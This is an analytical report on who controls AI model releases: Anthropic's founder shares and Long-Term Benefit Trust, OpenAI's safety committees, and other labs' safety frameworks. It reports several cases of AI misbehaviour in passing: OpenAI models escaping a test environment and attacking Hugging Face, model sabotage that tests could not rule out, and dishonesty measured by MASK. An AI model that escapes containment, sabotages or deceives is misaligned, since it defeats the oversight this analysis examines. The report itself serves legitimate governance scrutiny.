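The founders' Class F shares carry 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic sells. Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company between them, and their Class A and Class F shares together would give them at least 55% of the general vote. Each has pledged to give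 away 80% of their equity, which would cut their combined stake to about 2% of the company but leave Class F with 50.1% of the votes.

A majority of the founders at the company, currently four of the seven, must agree on how to vote the Class F share. Dario and Daniela Amodei would need the support of two of Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If no majority forms, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favor of a proposal, about 30 of the founders' 50.1 percentage points would go for it and 20 against, and it would pass by 60 to 40 overall. A split among the founders would leave the decision to ordinary shareholders, many of whom bought the stock to make money.

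Class F shareholders have no say over the directors the trust elects. As long as the trust exists in its present form, the founders can choose only a minority of the board.

### Who must agree to override the trust?

Anthropic meant its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be open to correction by stockholders. The lawyers who designed it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would rise over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, since they could apparently overrule, change or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not made public.

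An old version of the charter may show what those terms were. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about it, quotes a provision that required approval by either 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's share, or separate majorities of the founders' stock and of two groups of investors' stock. The post does not establish that this provision was the override. In the later charter, in force in October 2026, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. They could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust consented. Any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

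After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, without the support of the trustees or the public shareholders. On this reading, an override needs the founders' Class F vote, which normally takes four founders, and enough of the employees' Class E votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier reported that employees' special stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate matters, which fits Mowshowitz's conclusion.

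That makes the employees the only group outside the founders whose refusal would protect the trust under the new arrangement. Under an 85% rule, the founders, with about 55% of the votes, would have needed another 30 percentage points, or two-thirds of the other Class A votes. Outside investors could therefore have blocked them.

Employees are probably the better choice if the aim is safety. They include the people who test the models, and they can recognise a weak excuse for removing the trust. But they work for the founders, and many presumably own stock that would gain from a successful launch. How well they protect the trust also depends on the required majority. Popular founders could probably win the vote if half of the employees must agree, but if 80% must agree, a fairly small group of worried staff could block an override.

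### Who can enforce the trust agreement?

If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trust had elected, three parties could, according to Sharma, enforce the trust agreement in their own right: the voting trustees, Anthropic itself, and the founders' company, which holds the Class F share.

Outside shareholders face a much harder test. An investor, or a group acting together, must hold at least 10% of the voting power of the agreement's "Non-Trust Voting Shares", must have held it continuously for at least a year, and must keep it until the litigation ends. The calculation excludes the Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

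At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, a tenth of Anthropic's stock would cost $150 billion. The actual cost should be lower because Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes, presumably do not count, but it would probably still be tens of billions of dollars. If so, Amazon and Google also could not use their Class N shares to qualify. Anyone who first bought stock at the listing could not sue under the agreement for a year, however much they bought.

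Sharma notes that these limits apply to enforcing the trust agreement, not to every remedy a shareholder has. Without a threshold, a hedge fund with a few shares could sue the trustees whenever they chose a director it disliked, and the trust would spend its time on lawsuits. Even so, two of the three parties with an automatic right to sue are the company and its founders, whom the trust is supposed to check. If they broke the agreement, the trustees would have to enforce it themselves or rely on a very large shareholder to do so. Members of the public have no role in enforcement, and Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way to sue directors on the public's behalf for neglecting the company's mission.

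### A dispute, step by step

Suppose that in 2027 the RSO concludes that the tests of a new model cannot rule out sabotage, and refuses to approve its launch. The chief executive thinks the tests are good enough. Delay would be expensive, because Anthropic would presumably still have to pay most of its computing bills. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment to the filing in early November 2026 showed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and commitments to buy $895.4 billion worth of computing.

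The RSP has no rule for such a deadlock. The RSO can take the objection to Narasimhan and Liddell on the safety and risk committee, but the policy does not require the RSO to do so or the chief executive to wait for their opinion. If the two directors agree with the RSO, they can ask the full board to stop the launch.

The board can overrule management on safety because it supervises the chief executive and can dismiss him. If the board still had one empty seat and the old tie-break rule, the Responsible Scaling Officer's side would need four of the six votes, because the chief executive would decide a three-three tie.

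The trustees could then advise the board, request an outside review and have specialists examine the sabotage tests. If their directors had voted for the launch, the trustees could replace them with people more willing to refuse, but finding new directors takes weeks, and the company could release the model in the meantime. The trust would have a direct veto only if the case for launching relied heavily on competitors' models. Sharma advises investors to ask who makes sure Anthropic obtains such approvals before going ahead, and how it would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust, neither of which is specified in the RSP.

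Suppose the trust installs a board that blocks the launch. The founders cannot reverse this with the Class F share alone, because it does not let them elect those directors. They would need the employees' help to override the trust. They might also disagree among themselves, because the RSO is probably one of them. Kaplan would have one of seven votes on how to use the share, and if he persuaded three others, the founders would side with the trust.

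A court would be little help to the RSO at any stage. Launching a model over the officer's objection might violate the RSP, but it would not violate the trust agreement, so the right to enforce that agreement would not apply.

### Strong against one executive, weaker against all the founders

Sharma describes the trust's right to elect a board majority as "substantial institutional power". Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Both judgments can be right, because the trust's power depends on whom it opposes. It is powerful against a chief executive who has lost the confidence of the other founders, because its directors can dismiss him and he cannot get the votes to remove the trust. If the founders agree with one another and have the staff's support, the trust can delay a decision and make the dispute public, but it would probably lose in the end.

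The second situation is more worrying for safety because the RSO, as one of the founders, would be unlikely to object either. For an override, the founders would still have to ask thousands of employees to help them remove the company's best-known safeguard shortly before a launch that the trust considered dangerous, and customers and regulators would probably hear of it. The trustees know this, which gives them some bargaining power even if they could not win the contest.

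Anthropic defends the arrangement by describing the trust as an independent body that helps the company balance profit with its public mission, and the co-founders in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". KSL also quotes the company as wanting to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". There is a good argument for some kind of override, because trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody. If they became incompetent or fell under someone's influence, the company would need a way to remove them.

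But the founders are a poor choice to hold that power during a dispute over a launch, because they stand to profit from the launch. Anthropic could keep the override and reduce the danger by delaying any change to the trust by six months. The founders could still replace a bad group of trustees, but not in time to push through a particular model.

The balance will shift as the founders leave. Class F expires once fewer than three founders have been at Anthropic for 90 days in a row. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, so that shareholders cannot replace all the directors they elect at once. The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after Class F expires, which would leave the hardest safety decisions to people chosen by today's trustees and their successors.

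## Who can stop a release at OpenAI?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates decides whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on that decision but cannot block it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, can halt a release. This power has been part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware since October 2025.

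### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the process. The April 2025 version still appears to be in force, although OpenAI was preparing a new one in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and the "Critical" level if it would create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

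Staff first run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", which might be a laboratory study or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model needs safeguards, staff describe them in a Safeguards Report, with evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The SAG also makes the final decision in doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. A model outside the framework skips all these steps.

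The recommendation goes to what OpenAI calls its Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one year at a time. OpenAI says that Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation and that the group has no power to "filibuster", so members could not hold up a launch by refusing to finish their review.

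OpenAI has a separate fast-track procedure for emergencies in which a company can't wait for a committee, such as when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The filibuster rule also applies to ordinary launches. OpenAI's rules would allow a launch against the SAG's advice. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has a duty to approve model decisions, so a launch without the officer's approval would at least look like a breach of policy. The SAG is also less independent than Thompson's overseers, since the person who receives its advice can replace any of its members.

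If management rejects the SAG's advice, employees could find out, though the public might not. OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic also leaves itself room to respond to less careful competitors, but its board and its trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on this kind of argument. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule, so the SSC would have to step in on its own initiative.

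The framework is also out of date. OpenAI promised to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but had not done so when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026 that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy groups that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, objected that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards instead of drawing them from an existing standard. The SAG still had to judge whether those safeguards were sufficient, with few written criteria for doing so.

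In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. However, Not For Private Gain points out that only the Preparedness Framework makes the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. Breaking the newer framework can bring penalties under California's SB 53, but the SAG's more demanding duties therefore seem to rest on a voluntary promise.

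| Who | Chosen by | Part in a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | The chief executive or his designee | Assesses the risks and makes a recommendation | The chief executive or his designee |
| Chief executive or designee | The company's board appoints the chief executive | Makes the decision | The SSC and the board |
| SSC | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Can require safeguards or halt the release | Possibly the full nonprofit board |

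### How the committee became independent

The SSC began with much less power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it on May 28, 2024, the committee could make recommendations to the full board but could not stop a decision. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, led it. The other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. Five senior staff were also members, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

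After the 90-day review, OpenAI made the SSC an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, and Altman left. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee, along with the full board, would oversee model launches and have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

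The phrase "along with the full board" could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a release, in which case three or four directors could do it. It could also mean that the two must act together, in which case the committee would need to persuade a majority of the board, as Narasimhan and Liddell would at Anthropic. OpenAI also didn't say who decides whether a concern has been addressed. If the committee decides, it can block a release indefinitely, but if management decides, the delay could be short.

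The answers may be in a resolution that the board passed on September 15, 2024, the day before the announcement. OpenAI has not published the resolution, although Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called for its release.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later built its business in a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have run charitable programmes in fields such as health and education, with no stated role in AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed to satisfy both. It changed the plan, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object.

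Under the new structure, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, so the company's shareholders do not elect the committee's members. Shareholders can remove some of the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

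The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". An Anthropic executive can legitimately argue that a delay would cost too much money or let a rival get ahead, but an OpenAI director would have to explain how the cost or the rival affected the mission. This is not very hard, because a director could sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI wins.

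The SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the relevant risk thresholds would allow the release. So if a model passed every test in the Preparedness Framework and the SAG recommended releasing it, the committee could still refuse. This power is valuable because the tests cover only the dangers OpenAI has thought to test for.

Kolter must stay off the company's board while he chairs the committee, but he may attend all meetings of the board and its committees as an observer. He must also receive everything the directors regularly receive and any additional information they get about safety and security. This partly solves the information problem, but the clause does not automatically entitle him to a test result that management has kept from the whole board.

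Delaware's terms are similar, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They include the power to halt a release, Kolter's access to the company's board, and the rule that directors consider only the mission.

### Is it a veto?

Accounts of the SSC's power differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the committee could stop the release of a new product. Not For Private Gain described the nonprofit as having a veto over safety and security decisions. In an Associated Press interview, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter spoke more modestly of the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He said the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

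The SSC has the power to halt releases. OpenAI also agreed to a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" over company actions relating to safety and security. The California memorandum does not use the word "veto".

If a release needs the SSC's approval, the launch must wait until the committee finishes its review, whereas if the SSC only has a power to halt, the launch goes ahead unless the committee objects in time. The memorandum contains both an approval right and a power to halt, and the word "effective" makes it harder to tell which one governs an ordinary release. It could mean that the company never launches without the committee's agreement, or only that the committee could stop a launch if it wanted to. The reference to "current practice" does not help outsiders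 much, since that practice depends partly on the unpublished resolution of 2024.

The contract should settle the matter, but it is not public, and OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the SSC had any say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Any definition would presumably cover the release of a much more capable model. It is less clear whether the committee must approve a decision to resume a risky experiment, or to train a model in a way that makes its reasoning harder to monitor.

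On the whole, "veto" is a fair description of the committee's power over releases under the memorandum. The wording is much stronger than in 2024 because the committee can "halt" a release, not merely "delay" it, and the clause on halting does not mention the full board. The main doubt is whether the nonprofit's board could overrule its own committee, as boards often can.

### What the states can enforce

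Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. If OpenAI launched a model after the SSC had ordered a halt, California would have a fairly simple case. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The memorandum does not expressly require the state's consent to such a change, but OpenAI promised that the SSC "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so a court might well treat removing that power as a breach.

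The protection for the contract is weaker. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general any material amendment, which could mean after signing it. For larger changes, such as a sale of control of the company or a new mission, the nonprofit must give at least 21 days' notice before consenting, and California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review these changes. The memorandum does not provide experts to check whether a model is safe to release.

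A dangerous launch that the SSC had approved would be a harder case. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee failed to halt a release for commercial reasons, because its members would have neglected their duty to the mission. That is right in principle, but the state would have to prove what the directors were thinking, and the memorandum does not require the SSC to record its reasons. The campaign urged the attorneys general to demand a written record of each important decision, made at the time. That would be very little work for OpenAI and would discourage directors from approving something they could not defend in writing.

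The California Attorney General can question OpenAI's senior staff, who must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee, who must be available twice a year. The memorandum has no such provision for the SSC, although its members would know most about a disputed release. California has shown some interest in using its powers. It announced an investigation after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But lawsuits take months or years, so the state is better placed to punish a bad release than to prevent one.

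### Two boards with mostly the same members

The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of the company, nine of the nonprofit's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, all except Kolter and Paul Christiano. The nonprofit's power would be a strong check if different people ran the two organisations.

Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board on September 9, 2026. California and Delaware had given OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the nonprofit, and he joined about six weeks before the deadline. The California text requires a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. That reading seems strained, and even *OpenAI Report Card* counts the requirement as met. The bank executives David Vélez and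 Robin Vince had joined both boards in July.

Christiano has only one vote, but his expertise lets him ask questions about a safety test that most directors would not think of. A majority of the nonprofit's board is six votes, so he and Kolter would still need four of the nine shared directors to agree with them.

OpenAI named Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the members of its safety committee in September 2024. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to O'Brien, and Kolter was still its chair in September 2026. If the other three members have also stayed, all three sit on the company's board. Kolter would need two of them to vote with him to halt a release, assuming the committee decides by majority vote.

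For most purposes, the overlap is a serious weakness. If the company's directors neglected the mission, the nonprofit's board would have to remove them, and nine of its members would be voting on whether to remove themselves. Not For Private Gain concluded that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power over appointments would be "effectively meaningless".

The overlap should matter less for safety decisions, because a shared director must consider only the mission on both boards. Knowing the business can also help directors oversee it. Still, a director who has just approved a growth plan may find it hard to set the plan aside when making a safety decision, and nobody else can easily tell whether they have. OpenAI's remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties, which its chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

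Some directors also have money at stake. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant customers. None of this proves that anyone would approve an unsafe model, and delaying one release might not affect Cerebras. But Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, and a rule against business ties for SSC members would be just as reasonable.

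Even a director with no such ties helps to run a charity that gains when OpenAI grows. The nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will also receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this reward would bias the SSC towards speed. A director could more easily believe that a faster launch serves the mission if the money would go towards curing diseases rather than paying dividends.

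### The Head of Preparedness

OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the Head of Preparedness. The Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Aleksander Madry held the post in May 2024 and was one of the five staff on the original Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He moved to other research that summer. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him and left the post in 2025. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take the job in early 2026.

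The Head of Preparedness has no formal power over a release. OpenAI's decision-making rules assign duties to the SAG, its chair, Leadership and "the safety organization leader", but do not mention the Head of Preparedness. The holder's influence comes from running the tests and knowing the results. The post has also had three holders in about two years, which is high turnover for a job that depends on knowing an organisation's bad habits.

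In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

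The two sides disagree less than it seems. Both describe senior specialists who are each responsible for one kind of risk, and OpenAI did not say that anyone still led a separate Preparedness team. The team survived in the sense that people still do its work, but it probably no longer exists as a unit with its own head. *OpenAI Report Card* places the change right before the Hugging Face incident, while the Financial Times put it some weeks after the models' escape. The later date seems more likely because it comes from the original report.

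Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. This concern is reasonable because risks can combine. A model might be fairly good at both hacking and automating AI research, and the specialist in each subject might find it acceptable, even though the two abilities together could let it break into the systems used to train its successor. Somebody therefore has to put the assessments together. OpenAI says Jain does this, and the SAG should do it again when it reviews a release. Having one executive in charge of all three subjects may make accountability clearer than before, provided she has time for it alongside her other work. But the company has probably lost a group of people whose only job was to worry about catastrophes.

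### Can part-time directors keep up?

Kolter is a professor who runs a department, and D'Angelo is the chief executive of another company. Not For Private Gain calls it unrealistic to expect part-time directors, on their own, to exercise effective power over a company with thousands of employees and a rapidly changing technology. If each of four members gave the committee two days a month, it would have 96 working days a year, less than half of one full-time job. In that time they would have to oversee several major releases, the security of the models and activity inside the research teams.

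OpenAI could reply that running the tests is not the directors' job. Its staff run them, and the SAG examines the results. In 2024 the company promised the SSC briefings before major releases, regular reports on models already in use, and regular contact with the safety and security teams. Most boards oversee large companies this way, and a committee can accomplish quite a lot by reading a good summary and asking good questions.

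The best evidence for this view comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, and that many other times its requests for more information before a final review had ended up causing one. He also said that nobody had pushed back. A committee that was merely signing forms would not have made these requests. However, his testimony concerned problems the committee had noticed. It doesn't show how many the committee missed, and a part-time committee would miss the ones that nobody put in its briefing.

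Having its own staff would help the SSC most with those. An adviser who worked only for the committee could read the full Capabilities Report, talk to the people who ran the tests, and tell Kolter when a brief caveat in an appendix needed close attention. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that is part of the campaign, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Some staff may be helping the SSC without a public announcement.

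Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labour differently in the same trial. He testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may only have meant that the nonprofit does not do research. But if he thought of the SSC as one of the nonprofit's main responsibilities, he would probably have mentioned it.

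Under the California memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models and advanced research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates this as a duty to staff the SSC. The clause covers the nonprofit as a whole and does not mention the committee. Still, six directors could vote to give Kolter ten full-time experts, and the company would have to pay for them.

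## Whom do other AI developers hold responsible?

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI all publish safety frameworks, but none of the frameworks names the person who approves a high-risk release. Meta identifies the decision-maker only by job title, Microsoft assigns the decision to a group of executives, and Amazon assigns it to an undefined "senior leadership". Google DeepMind refers to a "governance function", and xAI does not identify the decision-maker. The French developer Mistral and three leading Chinese developers have no published framework.

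### Who approves a high-risk release

A high-risk release is, roughly, the launch of a model that has crossed one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons.

The frameworks differ in age. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's May document, dates from February. Meta announced version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 8 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI's current text (2026) took effect on June 30. Amazon's framework has no date or version number, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed a framework with the same title in March 2025, so Amazon's text may be about a year older than the rest.

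| Developer | Framework | Who approves a high-risk release | Does the approver also run research or products? | Board's stated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | The "appropriate governance function" | Unclear | None in the governance section |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Unclear, but their stated job is governance | General oversight |
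| Meta | Version 2, April 8, 2026 | The Chief AI Officer; one passage also lets the Director of Alignment and Risk approve | Yes, in the Chief AI Officer's case | Oversight of product and regulatory compliance |
| Amazon | No date or version | "Senior leadership" | Unclear, but the head of the model team receives the risk report | None in the governance section |
| xAI | June 30, 2026 | No approver given | Unclear | None |
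| Mistral | None published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | None published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The table has gaps where companies have not published the information. Google presumably has people who sign off on its Gemini models, and the boards of Amazon and Google's parent company oversee management whether or not a safety framework mentions them. But a company that has not published who decides can give the decision to someone more likely to agree without breaking any public promise.

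### Approvers who also build the models

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk first assign each model a risk level, based on tests run without safeguards. That level determines which protections the model needs. Once these are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. Meta's framework is inconsistent about who can then approve the model. One passage lets either official approve it, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for every deployment.

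The director cannot block a launch alone on either reading. If one official's approval is enough, the Chief AI Officer can approve a model that the director has refused. If only the Chief AI Officer's approval counts, the director is an adviser. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer appears to be in a stronger position, because a launch there seems to need both the officer's and the chief executive's approval.

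Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also supervises the director. He therefore judges whether his own organisation's models are safe to release, with a subordinate as the main specialist check on him. Jared Kaplan has a similar conflict of interest at Anthropic, but he shares the decision with someone who is not his subordinate.

Meta requires the Chief AI Officer to give the director enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk assessment. This promise is valuable, but the Chief AI Officer also decides how much is enough, and a larger safety team might delay that officer's launches.

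At Amazon, the team that runs the tests must report any model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and later reviews the evidence that they work, as part of the decision to launch. Amazon does not specify whether these leaders are the same three people. If they are, the senior vice president helps approve the safeguards for a model that his or her own team built. The chief security officer might disagree with that approval, and Amazon's framework has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

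Microsoft comes closest to separating the two jobs. It describes its approvers by their responsibility for the company's AI governance programme, and internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. Unusually, the approvers must also assess whether the staff who wrote the recommendation made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, so they can't simply assume that the evaluators would have mentioned any problem.

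The words "or their delegates" weaken the arrangement because Microsoft sets no limit on who may serve as a delegate. An executive could apparently hand the decision to someone more junior, or to someone with a product to launch. Executives need to delegate routine approvals, but Microsoft could reasonably require them to decide personally on a model that reached the high or critical level before safeguards.

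### Reviewers and risk owners

Most of these companies have people who review the risk but don't make the final decision on release. Meta's research and product teams review the assessment of remaining risk, joined "as needed" by a group of reviewers from several disciplines. Google DeepMind mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating problems. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in much the same position, but OpenAI has published more about what its group does and who appoints it.

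Google DeepMind may be an exception, because its unnamed governance function could be a committee with the power to decide. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company can release it to outside users only after the function has accepted the remaining risk. The same rule covers risky uses inside the company when a model might undermine human control or speed up AI research. The function can also let a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, skip the main capability assessment.

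All this makes it odd that Google DeepMind does not say in its governance section what the function is. The section is three sentences long. In one, the company states that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities at every level, but it does not say who holds any of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticizes the section as thin, which seems fair. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also found it unclear which Google body could halt a release independently of the executives.

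xAI, which makes the Grok models, has a different arrangement. It designates "risk owners", a term from corporate risk management for people who each look after a particular risk. xAI makes them responsible for reducing the risks it has identified and for watching for serious incidents. This should reduce diffusion of responsibility, and a colleague who notices a gap in the biology tests knows whom to tell.

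But xAI's framework does not specify whether a launch would stop if the owner of the cyber risk concluded that a new model was too dangerous, or who would make the decision if it didn't. It also does not make anyone responsible for assessing the combined risk. Constantin worries that no single team at OpenAI sees the whole picture. That concern applies even more to xAI, which divides responsibility by risk and identifies nobody above the owners.

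xAI's risk owners have also lost a duty. Under the previous framework, which xAI (2025) last updated on December 30, they carried out periodic audits to enforce it. The June text drops this and relies on "ongoing legal and compliance reviews". The change may not be a loss, since people who audit their own work are poor auditors, and a compliance department might do better. In the EU's Code of Practice, ownership of a risk and assurance are separate functions, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) sets out in its comparison of company frameworks with the code. But xAI has not published who carries out the reviews or to whom they report.

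### How much is left to judgment

Who approves a release matters less if the rules largely settle the decision in advance. Microsoft's framework partly does this. It grades dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and requires a model to be at low or medium once its safeguards are in place. If Microsoft can't reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment. An executive who approved a model still rated high after safeguards would clearly be breaking the framework.

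The published grades cover only three of the five dangers Microsoft tracks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The company is still working out how to evaluate models for loss of control and harmful manipulation, and what level of risk to accept, so its approvers have no published standard for either. Even where grades exist, the approvers must also decide whether the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, which can't be determined from a table of capabilities.

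xAI has moved towards more judgment. The December framework contained two numerical conditions for release. Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The second was a very low bar, since a model that lied 45% of the time would have passed. Still, anyone with the results could have checked whether xAI had kept to its rule. The June framework contains neither number and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment".

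The new text is also firmer about when to release a model. In December, xAI said the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a test had revealed. Now it will go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. This partly answers the Future of Life Institute, which reviewed evidence up to June 3 and complained that no procedure connected a breached threshold to a release decision. xAI has now connected the two, but it doesn't identify who judges whether the risks are acceptable.

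Google DeepMind also leaves a lot to judgment and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. One factor the governance function may consider is marginal risk, such as whether another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's framework, Google DeepMind's has no extra approval step for decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk, so the same unidentified function can decide that the marginal risk is acceptable and approve the release.

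Developers have to use judgment because nobody has a reliable formula for the risk that a new model poses. But the weaker the written criteria, the more important it is to identify the decision-maker. It hardly matters who reads the score when a model must score below 5% on a test, but if someone must decide what is "acceptable", the public needs to know whether that person is a safety specialist or the head of sales. Google DeepMind and xAI rely heavily on judgment, yet they reveal the least about who exercises it.

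### Why a job title is not a name

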